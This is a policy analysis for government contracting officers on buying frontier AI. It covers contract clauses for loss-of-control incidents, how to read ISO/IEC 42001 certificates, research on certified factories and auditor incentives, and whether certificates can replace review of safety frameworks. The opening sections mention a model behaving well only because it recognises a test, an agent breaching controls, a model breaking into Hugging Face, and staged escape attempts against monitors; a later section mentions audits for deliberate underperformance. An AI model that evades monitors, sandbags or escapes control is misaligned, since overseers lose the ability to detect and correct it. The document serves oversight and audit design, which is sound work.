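A drafter can't adapt the supplement to loss of control by changing a few words. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, but a loss-of-control incident can happen without anyone using the model to do harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is also very little history from which to estimate how often such incidents happen or how bad they get. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well in a test only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

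So the terms have to rest on incidents and on the controls around the model. They also have to apply from training onwards, because developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them. The best source of wording is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the October guidance from NIST and two other agencies. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's controls without being instructed to. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment. An agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page would not cause one, because the guidance counts that as an instructed action.

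The practices are voluntary, so a drafter has to supply the duty:

"After a control incident or near-miss, the contractor shall halt the affected activity, notify the agency within 24 hours, and resume only when an agency-approved reviewer confirms that containment works."

The break-in at Hugging Face would have triggered this clause, but only after someone noticed it. A contractor that monitors badly will have few incidents to report and look safer than one that monitors well. The contract therefore needs duties that apply before an incident. The guidance recommends limiting agents' network access, with a strict list of permitted connections where possible. An assessor can check such a list much as a CMMC assessor checks multifactor authentication.

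The agency could also test the monitoring by having its own team stage 20 escape attempts. If B's monitors caught only 12, B would have to fix them before continuing training. Even if they caught all 20, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence only that they catch at least about 86% of similar attempts, and a real escape might look quite different.

The contract also needs its own severity scale, because the guidance leaves severity scores to future work. An agent causes an incident whether it sends an unauthorised email or copies its own weights to an outside server, but only the second should stop a training run for weeks.

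## How to read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A contracting officer who proposes terms like these may get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in reply. Suppose Contractor B attaches one to its bid and suggests it covers most of the agency's questions. Checking the certificate properly takes more than a few minutes because most of the useful information is in other documents.

### Who issued it

An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, approves the certification body that audits the client and issues the certificate. For example, Schellman Compliance, which ANAB accredits, issued the certificate that Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

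Accreditation bodies approve a firm for one standard at a time. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has certified management systems for decades, but the UK Accreditation Service approved it for ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. BSI has since announced that ANAB has approved it too. So B's certificate could come from a well-known firm whose accreditation covers only ISO 9001. The officer should check that the firm's entry in the accreditation body's directory includes ISO/IEC 42001.

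The officer should also confirm that the certificate is still valid. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page refers customers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates. The certification body must confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, though in exceptional cases it can withhold some details at the client's request, such as for security reasons.

Two standards govern certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces most of both.

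Because B pays the firm that audits it, the rules bar that firm from advising B on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out B's internal audits. The people who did the audit can't also decide whether to grant the certificate.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. Someone with four years in data protection and one year working on a retailer's chatbot could qualify.

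The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's technical area, but "technical area" means a field such as natural language processing or fraud detection. The rules don't require anyone on the team to be able to judge whether B's laboratory task is a fair stand-in for making a weapon. The certification body can bring in a technical expert to work under an auditor's direction, and the officer should ask whether it did.

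Team leaders normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period, which seems to last until the end of 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough. Schellman certified Anthropic about six months before ISO published the final version of these rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

### What the scope covers

The scope statement identifies the part of the company that the auditors examined. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certificate to give the scope by type of activity, product and service, "without being misleading or ambiguous". The certificate must also give the client's name and location, the edition of the standard and the expiry date. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to give the version of the Statement of Applicability.

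The scope may not be on the first page. The first page of an ISO 9001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google refers readers to a scoping section at the back. A contractor that sends only the first page of such a certificate has left out the scope, which is the most important part.

The officer should first compare the legal entity on the certificate with the one bidding. Oracle, for example, names Oracle America, Inc. as the holder and lists separate management systems for its cloud AI, health and life sciences services. A bid from a different Oracle company, or for a service outside those systems, would need another certificate.

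For a frontier developer, it is harder to determine whether the scope includes training and internal use. ISO/IEC 42001 lets B choose its scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". This makes it harder for B to leave out the division that trains its models, since training is surely a significant process for the model B sells. But B could still leave out next year's model, even if its staff are already using it, because that model is a different AI system.

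#### Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as covering "our AI management system" and does not list products or activities. The company directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the legal entity but gives no scope either. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends users of its consumer products to another page. The scope may therefore be defined by product, but the help page doesn't confirm this.

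Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covers some models that only its staff use. If the certificate covers only commercial products, those models fall outside it. An officer should get the certificate and ask Anthropic in writing whether it covers these models.

The announcement says that the certification "builds on" existing work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not say that Schellman checked whether Anthropic follows the policy. If Anthropic had made the policy part of its management system, Schellman would have had reason to check, because auditors compare a client's conduct with the documents in that system as well as with the standard. The most useful question an officer can ask any frontier developer about its certificate is probably whether its management system includes its safety framework.

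#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives a broader scope. The management system covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models", and OpenAI acts as both a producer and a provider of AI. A producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, so the scope should include at least some training.

Whether the certificate covers unreleased models is less clear. The model that broke into Hugging Face was neither a consumer nor a business product at the time. OpenAI could argue that the word "models" includes it, and an officer could argue that "consumer and business" limits "models" too. On that narrower reading, the certificate covers less than OpenAI's own safety rules, which now extend to research and internal deployment.

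OpenAI writes that it maintains a certification for ISO/IEC 27001 but a management system for ISO/IEC 42001, and any company could maintain a management system without an outside audit. The difference in wording may well be accidental, since a badge on the same page reads "ISO 42001 Certified" and CEPA counts OpenAI among the certificate holders. But the page doesn't name the certification body, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of products and standards, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. An officer should ask for the certificate instead of relying on the badge.

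Google Cloud lists "Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, and Gemini (App)". These are products, and the list doesn't include Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models and has its own safety framework. An agency buying Gemini through Google Cloud would learn that auditors had examined how Google manages that service, but it would still have to ask whether the auditors had also examined how Google DeepMind tests a new model's ability to help with weapons.

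### What the auditors did

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study how B has designed its management system, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether B is ready for a full audit. They write a report and point out any problems that could count as failures later, so B has time to fix them.

In stage 2, the auditors check that the management system works in practice and that B "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and read records. If B's procedure requires an uplift trial before each release, they can ask to see the trial results and compare the trial dates with the release dates.

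Auditors check only a sample of a contractor's records. Suppose a contractor released 40 model updates last year and skipped its own safety check on two of them. An auditor who picks eight updates at random has about a 64% chance of missing both. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client that they worked from a sample and to include a disclaimer about it in their report.

B can also withhold some material from the auditors. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether any records, source code or data are too sensitive to share, and then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. B might well withhold the details of its weapons trial, for good reasons, and the certificate would not show whether it had.

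#### Major and minor nonconformities

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. If B released a model that had exceeded its own limit and nobody noticed, that would probably be major. A missing signature on an otherwise complete record would probably be minor.

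The certification body must verify that B has corrected any major nonconformities before it issues the certificate. If this takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the auditors must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, B needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a company can hold a valid certificate while known problems remain.

Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement. An auditor who thinks B's limit of 3 is reckless has no requirement to cite, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets B set its own risk criteria. The auditor can mention an opportunity for improvement but is not allowed to recommend a specific solution, such as lowering the limit to 1.5.

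#### Three years and what happens in between

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. It also carries out a recertification audit before the certificate expires. If Schellman decided to certify Anthropic in January 2025, the first surveillance audit was due by January 2026, and the certificate should expire around January 2028.

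Surveillance audits cover internal audits, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and a selection of other areas, but they don't have to cover the whole system. Companies sometimes make them sound more thorough than they are. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reported in 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had been "recertified" for the second consecutive year, but Microsoft first received that certificate only in March 2025. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls the same event a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better. The auditors found no nonconformities, which is a good result for Microsoft, but they may have checked less than "recertified" suggests.

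B has to tell its certification body without delay about major changes to its management system, but a new model doesn't obviously count as one. B could therefore release several models in the year between two audits without notifying the certification body. The certification body can also suspend a certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid, so the officer should check its status again on the day of the award. The contract should require B to report any suspension.

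### How many days the audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 has an annex for calculating audit time, based largely on how many people do AI-related work within the scope. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives these figures, attributing them to the standard:

| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer or provider | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
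| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 66–85 | 11 days | 7.5 days | 15 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Suppose B has 100 people who work full-time on AI and another 100 who spend half their time on it, which makes 150 full-time equivalents. B both produces and provides AI, so it has several roles, and the table gives 17.5 auditor days. Three auditors would finish in about six working days.

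The auditors have to cover seven clauses and up to 38 controls in that time. Eight-hour days give them 140 hours, or about three hours for each clause or control, including report writing. Surveillance audits commonly take about a third as long as the initial audit, so B could expect roughly six auditor days a year after that.

If B instead certified only a 40-person product team, the estimate would fall to 11.5 days, so a narrower scope makes the audit cheaper as well as easier to pass.

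Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, but the largest frontier developers employ thousands. Roughly doubling the headcount, from the 66–85 band to the 126–175 band, adds 2.5 days to the audit. If each further doubling added the same, a developer with 2,400 people in scope would need about 27.5 days. This is a rough guess. The officer doesn't have to rely on it, because the certification body must record how long the audit took and why.

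The certification audit of B's whole management system would take 17.5 days. By comparison, the red-team exercise in the biological misuse supplement is 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days, of attempts to get past one model's safeguards.

### Papers to request beyond the certificate

The officer should start with the version of the Statement of Applicability cited on the certificate. It shows which of the 38 controls B left out and why, and it should show whether B added any controls of its own for catastrophic risk.

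ISO/IEC 27001 also requires a Statement of Applicability (SoA), so an officer could easily receive the wrong one. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an "ISO SoA", but the portal's text mentions certification to ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards, not ISO/IEC 42001. An officer who downloads a document with that name should check which standard it belongs to.

The audit report is more informative than the certificate. It must state which sites and units the auditors visited, the dates, their findings, any unresolved issues, whether they did any of the work remotely, and whether they considered the scope appropriate. The officer should ask for both the initial report and the latest surveillance report.

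Other useful papers are:

- B's risk criteria and risk treatment plan, which should contain the limit of 3 and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk
- the list of nonconformities, with B's plans for correcting them
- a list of anything B withheld from the auditors
- a list of the models in scope, including unreleased ones
- the calculation of audit time

The certification body owns the audit report and can't give a third party information about B without B's written consent. The agency should therefore get access through the contract: "The contractor shall provide the Statement of Applicability and the full report of each audit in the current certification cycle, and consents to the certification body discussing them with the agency." B may ask to remove trade secrets first, which is reasonable for source code but much less so for findings or the scope.

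### Which frontier developers hold certificates

By the end of 2026, most of the best-known American developers had announced at least one certificate or appeared in CEPA's list of holders. Google Cloud was early. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced its certification in December 2024. The scopes below come from the companies' own descriptions, except Amazon's, which comes from CEPA.

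| Company | Published scope | Certification body |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system", with no products listed in the announcement | Schellman, accredited by ANAB |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models | Not named on its security page |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named on its compliance page |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind, for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
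| Amazon | Parts of its AI operations, through Amazon Web Services | Not named by CEPA |

Microsoft says the International Accreditation Service accredits Mastermind, so that chain is complete for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A separate Microsoft announcement covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. IBM also holds a certificate from Schellman for its Granite models, though these are not among the most capable on the market. CEPA's list does not include Meta, which is a reason to ask Meta for a certificate but not proof that it has none.

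An agency needs to check a certificate's scope as well as the company's name. A certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, covers how Microsoft manages that office assistant, so an agency buying a different Microsoft product needs to look for a different certificate.

### Signs of a weak certificate

A certificate with no nonconformities isn't necessarily weak, since a well-run company may have none. These signs are more worrying:

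- **No accreditation for this standard.** The certificate has no accreditation body's mark, or the certification body's accreditation covers only other standards. A certificate that names ISO as the issuer is worse, because ISO doesn't issue any.
- **An issuer that also gave advice.** The firm that designed B's management system, or a company under the same control, then certified it.
- **A scope that misses the risk.** The certificate covers a sales office, a single product or a different subsidiary, while the team that trains the models is outside it.
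- **Missing details.** The certificate has no expiry date, no scope page or no version number for the Statement of Applicability.
- **An overdue audit.** More than a year has passed since the decision to certify, and B can't produce a surveillance report.
- **Too little audit time.** The auditors spent three days on a company for which the published table gives 17.5, and nobody can explain the difference.
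- **Claims about the product.** B advertises "an ISO 42001 certified model". The rules forbid clients to imply that the certification body has certified a product, and the certificate must say that it doesn't authorise product labels. Even large companies can be loose about this. Google Cloud describes its products as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", although the standard applies to the system for managing them.
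- **A refusal to share the papers.** B offers the certificate freely but won't show the Statement of Applicability or the audit report to a customer who has agreed to keep them confidential.

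## Whether a certificate can replace review of a safety framework

Suppose Contractor B's certificate has none of these weaknesses. An accredited firm issued it, its scope includes the team that trains the models, and B provides a clean audit report. The contracting officer has B's 60-page safety framework but no colleague who can judge it. There is a reasonable case for accepting the certificate and leaving the framework unread.

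### What substitution would save

Most of the leading American developers now hold at least one certificate, but few people can judge a safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, had between 21 and 50 staff. If every agency asked these specialists for help with every bid, most bidders would wait a long time.

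A certificate costs the agency very little because the contractor pays for the audit. An accreditation body also oversees the auditors, whereas nobody checks a contracting officer's review of a safety framework.

Accepting a certificate in place of review would spare contractors some repetition too. If ten agencies bought B's model and each spent 30 staff days reviewing B's framework, the government would spend 300 staff days on one document, and B would answer the same questions ten times. Repeated reviews would also expose sensitive material to more outsiders, which is a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

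The best argument for substitution is that a competent audit of B's management may well protect the public better than an incompetent review of B's thresholds. An agency officer with no training in biology is unlikely to spot a bad uplift trial by reading about it. Management system auditors are also trained to look for organisational failures, such as OpenAI's lapse in monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

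Agencies could share one good review, which weakens the argument about repetition. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, has long worked roughly this way. The cloud provider hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against controls that the government chose, and other agencies reuse the results. Sharing reviews would save most of the 300 days, and agencies would not have to treat a general management certificate as proof of safety.

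### What the auditors would not have judged

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, in which the outsider asks whether the framework and how the company carries it out would keep the risk low enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much closer to a compliance review, because the auditors don't decide whether a limit of 3 is acceptable. If the agency doesn't decide either, B's own decision stands.

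The auditors might not be able to judge the limit even if asked. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review a developer. They rated specialist AI audit firms, whose services include ISO/IEC 42001 audits, medium on AI expertise and low on handling sensitive information. They also noted that these firms mostly work on products built with AI rather than on the underlying models. They rated the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise and high on everything else. Evaluation firms such as METR had the AI expertise but had never done a compliance review.

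These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a certification body can hire a specialist to fill a gap in its expertise. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives it little reason to hire a virologist. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues point out that this and similar standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

A certificate can also become outdated between audits. If B replaces its main model every four months and the auditors visit once a year, each model has a one-in-three chance of being in use when they arrive. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", since a developer can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool without training a new model.

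The agency may not learn much from the audit in any case. Companies commonly advertise a certificate but keep the audit report confidential. Homewood and colleagues think that a bare statement that a review took place gives outsiders minimal assurance. The agency can fix this by requiring the report in the contract.

B chooses and pays its auditor, and this problem is harder to fix. An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, but also a reason to be strict, because companies tend to seek out auditors with good reputations. Research on older certification schemes gives some idea of which pressure is stronger.

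### Certified factories and the Clean Air Act

ISO 14001, the environmental management system standard ISO published in 1996, is the closest precedent. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organisation set its own targets. A factory can hold a certificate and still pollute heavily, provided it manages its pollution as the standard requires.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified American facilities obeyed air pollution law better than they would have without certification. For 3,709 facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance. Facilities choose whether to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison could merely show that well-run facilities are more likely to seek one. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated how likely each facility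 was to get certified, using its size, past violations, inspections and emissions.

They found that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months over the two years. The average facility was out of compliance for about 2.7 months, so the effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about a week to nearly three and a half months. The adjustment also assumes that a facility's emissions affected its later compliance only by influencing whether it got certified. That is debatable, but the researchers got similar results without this assumption. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also reduced their emissions more than the rest.

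Potoski and Prakash suspected that outside audits deter deliberate violations and that the management system catches accidental ones. They had no direct evidence for either mechanism, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers a hint that audits matter. It also required members to adopt management practices, but it had no compulsory outside audits at the time and did not seem to reduce members' pollution.

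Supporters of replacing review with certification can fairly cite this work, but the government officials in it still inspected certified facilities and decided for themselves whether each one complied. All nine state and federal regulators interviewed thought a certificate showed some commitment. One of them, from Wisconsin, said that very few regulators would give certified facilities "an auto pass".

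Later evidence is less encouraging. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Among the certified facilities, those that had put the standard into practice thoroughly did better than their uncertified counterparts, and the rest did not. Both groups had the same certificate, so a customer could not have told them apart by the certificate alone.

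The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because obeying the law and performing well environmentally are different outcomes. A certificate could help a factory keep its permits in order without making it unusually clean. The equivalent for B would be a company that files every record on time and keeps its limit of 3.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply depending partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers. This weakens the case for letting a certificate fully replace review, because an agency that accepts the certificate and stops checking removes one of the pressures on the contractor to comply fully.

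### Quality certificates and injuries at work

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has a longer record than ISO/IEC 42001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters grew faster in sales, jobs and pay.

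The results on safety were weaker. Adopters became slightly more likely to report no injuries that qualified for workers' compensation, but the researchers found no evidence that the total or average cost of injuries changed. This isn't a failure of ISO 9001, which isn't a safety standard, but it suggests that better management in general doesn't reliably reduce a specific harm that the management system wasn't designed to reduce.

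Matching also can't remove every difference between the companies. A firm that expects to grow may seek a certificate to win new customers, and a study would then attribute to the certificate growth that would have happened anyway. The same problem affects any claim that certification makes AI developers safer.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for ISO certificates. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change to this arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

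They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

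Auditors under the old system mostly reported what their clients wanted. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because a false report of compliance had become harder to get.

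Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this experiment is much better evidence of cause than the comparisons of certified and uncertified firms. It can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has, in one way, less temptation to misreport than Gujarat's auditors had. The government set the soot limit in Gujarat, so auditors had to misreport the soot to pass a plant that exceeded it. B set its own limit, so its auditor can truthfully report 1.8 and still give B a clean report. Once a contract imposes a limit of 1.5, the auditor faces pressure more like that in Gujarat, and the agency has more reason to control who does the audit.

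### How much carries over to a handful of developers

The factories in these studies faced limits set by others. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the Clean Air Act, and the Gujarat plants had legal standards for each pollutant. The research therefore supports using certification to help a company keep to an outside limit, but not to replace that limit, which is what full substitution would mean for B.

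Outcomes are also easier to check in factories than in AI development. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions repeatedly, but a developer might manage catastrophic risk badly for years without a catastrophe, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of good risk management. Averages over 151 factories are also a poor guide to five companies, any one of which could be an exception.

A certificate is probably a weaker signal in AI than it was for factories. Potoski and Prakash argue that outsiders can learn something from a certificate because it is costly to earn and not everybody has one. Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, a noticeable expense for a small factory. A few dozen auditor days would be a negligible expense for a frontier developer that spends billions on computing. And when nearly every bidder has a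 certificate, it no longer helps an agency choose between them.

Random assignment would transfer less well than some of the other Gujarat reforms because it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. For biological uplift, the pool may contain three or four organisations, some of which may already work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries consider an auditor's independence doubtful once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees, and that a firm specialising in frontier AI could hardly stay below that share with so few possible clients.

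Neither paying auditors from a common fund nor repeating their work requires a large pool. An agency could have another team rerun ten randomly chosen test results from B's audit. If a fifth of the audit's results were wrong, the team would find at least one error about 89% of the time. Rerunning a full uplift trial would take months, so this check would work best for red-team attempts and automated tests.

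### How certified developers score on safety

Independent ratings offer a rough check on whether certified developers have better safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the companies. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, scores how well companies manage risk. The table lists their 2025 results alongside the certificates described earlier.

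| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Yes, according to CEPA | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Google Cloud has one; its published scope doesn't name Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | Not on CEPA's list | D | D | 22% |

The companies with certificates did better than Meta in the index, but Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings. Both patterns are weak evidence because they come from only four companies and two rating schemes, and the scope of one certificate is doubtful.

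None of this shows that certificates improve safety. Anthropic had the best grade in the index in December 2024, the month before it announced its certificate. A company that cares about safety, or about looking safe, may both publish a detailed framework and pay for an audit. Some companies may also have received their 2025 grades before their certificates.

The grades themselves are more useful to an agency than how the companies rank. No company got above a C+ overall in 2025, and in both editions none got above a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. So a developer could hold an accredited certificate even though a panel of experts thought it had almost no credible plan for loss of control.

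Brundage and colleagues point out that rating schemes mostly grade published documents, and that the index relies partly on experts' subjective judgement. An agency shouldn't reject a bid over a letter grade, but a D on the risk the contract covers is a good reason to read the framework.

### Reviewing the framework itself

Homewood and colleagues describe how an outside reviewer can assess a company against its own framework by turning each vague promise into specific checks. If the company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, the reviewer might check whether it has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it reviews its threat model every quarter. For B, the reviewer could check whether staff fixed the trial's method before seeing the data, whether anyone dropped participants afterwards, and whether the person who signed off the 1.8 had read the full results.

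The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer sees. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues suggest, an accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public documents, and the company need not delay anything if it fails the review. An agency might learn less from that than from a good ISO/IEC 42001 audit. In a more ambitious version, the accountants work with an evaluation firm, and together they interview staff and read internal reports every 12 months. The company holds back certain releases until it complies in a few key areas. Staff may still keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation, so the researchers recommend private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

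Even the ambitious version is still a compliance review, so B would pass if it kept to its limit of 3. The review is better targeted than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because the reviewer starts from B's promises about catastrophic risk instead of general management duties. Anthropic commissions such reviews, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has also committed to them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further. Their auditors would check a developer's claims, look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and compare its practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

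- **Level 1** takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test several versions of one system, with the filters on and off, and see some internal information.
- **Level 2** takes months at least. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.
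- **Level 3** lasts for years, with full access to the models and the freedom to examine any area of concern.
- **Level 4** adds continuous checks meant to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

They recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, so even audits at the lowest level had barely begun.

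A level 2 audit would resolve several questions that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leaves open. The auditors could repeat part of B's trial with their own comparison group and test whether a misspelling gets past A's filter. They could also check whether B's limit of 3 is out of line with the rest of the industry, though the comparison would favour B if other developers also used limits near 3. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for such audits.

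Many of the contributors work for organisations that could sell these audits or already do similar work, so they have an interest in the proposal, much as certification bodies do in certificates. They are fairly open about the danger of auditors depending on their clients, and suggest looking into having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for the audits. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence, and to specify the level of assurance and the risks covered.

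Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A federal agency could require its contractors to hand over those audit reports, which would take them very little extra work. The officer would have to find out what the auditors measured the company against. If they used only B's own framework, B's limit would pass that audit too. An agency that signs a contract in 2027 will also need some other check for at least a year.

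### Three decisions open to an agency

An agency can accept the certificate in place of its own review, accept it for some things (partial credit), or ignore it. The table shows what the agency would not review itself under the first two choices, assuming the certificate is sound and its scope covers the whole company. Under partial credit, the agency relies on the auditors for record-keeping, staff competence, internal audits and the correction of failures, and reviews everything else itself.

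| Question | Unreviewed under full substitution | Unreviewed under partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Whether the developer's list is complete | Nothing |
| Stages | Whether it tests models before staff use them | Whether routine reassessments happen on schedule |
| Measurement | Whether the trial is sound | Nothing |
| Threshold | Whether a limit of 3 is acceptable | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Whether they would stop a determined user | Nothing |
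| Model weights | Whether security is strong enough for the likely thieves | Nothing |
| Who can stop | Whether that person is independent of sales | Whether staff follow the approval process day to day |
| Evidence | Whether the records support the developer's conclusions | Whether the records are complete |

#### Full substitution

Replacing review entirely with a certificate leaves a gap in every row, and the gap in the threshold row is enough to let B keep its limit of 3.

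A certificate is no better a substitute for review when the purchase is small, such as 50 chatbot accounts for a regional office, because the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon doesn't depend on how many accounts the office buys. The size of the purchase affects only how much effort the office can justify and how much influence it has over B. A small office would do better to rely on a larger agency's review of the same model than on a certificate.

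#### Partial credit

Partial credit fits the evidence best. The ISO 14001 studies suggest that a certified management system can help a company keep to an outside limit, at least when the company takes the system seriously and customers keep watching. The agency would use its scarce specialists on the trial, the threshold, the safeguards and the weights, and leave the training records to the auditors. A clause could read:

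The agency accepts an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of record-keeping, staff competence, internal audit and corrective action if it covers every team that trains, tests or runs the model and the contractor supplies the latest audit report. The certificate is not evidence that any test, threshold or safeguard is adequate.

A bidder without a certificate should be able to prove the same things in another way. Otherwise, the clause would shut out a new developer that has good safeguards but no time to get certified.

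The agency can rely more on the certificate after the award, once B's management system includes the agency's limit. It could then review B's framework again only when B changes it, trains a much more capable model or has an incident. The agency should still have some of the auditors' work repeated, since Gujarat's auditors also looked reliable until someone repeated their soot measurements.

The main danger is that a certificate meant to earn partial credit gradually comes to replace the whole review. A busy reviewer who sees a certificate in the file may assume that someone has already dealt with the hard questions. The last sentence of the clause helps prevent this, as does requiring a named official to sign the threshold decision separately.

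#### No credit

An agency that gives no credit for a certificate reviews all eight questions itself. Its specialists might spend a week checking training records and have only two days left for the uplift trial. The agency would also be ignoring useful evidence, because an audit report with three unresolved failures is worth reading whatever the agency thinks of certificates.

The officer should give the certificate no credit and ask B for the underlying records if the certificate covers the wrong part of the company or B won't share the audit report. The officer should do the same if one firm has certified B for many years and gets a large share of its income from B.
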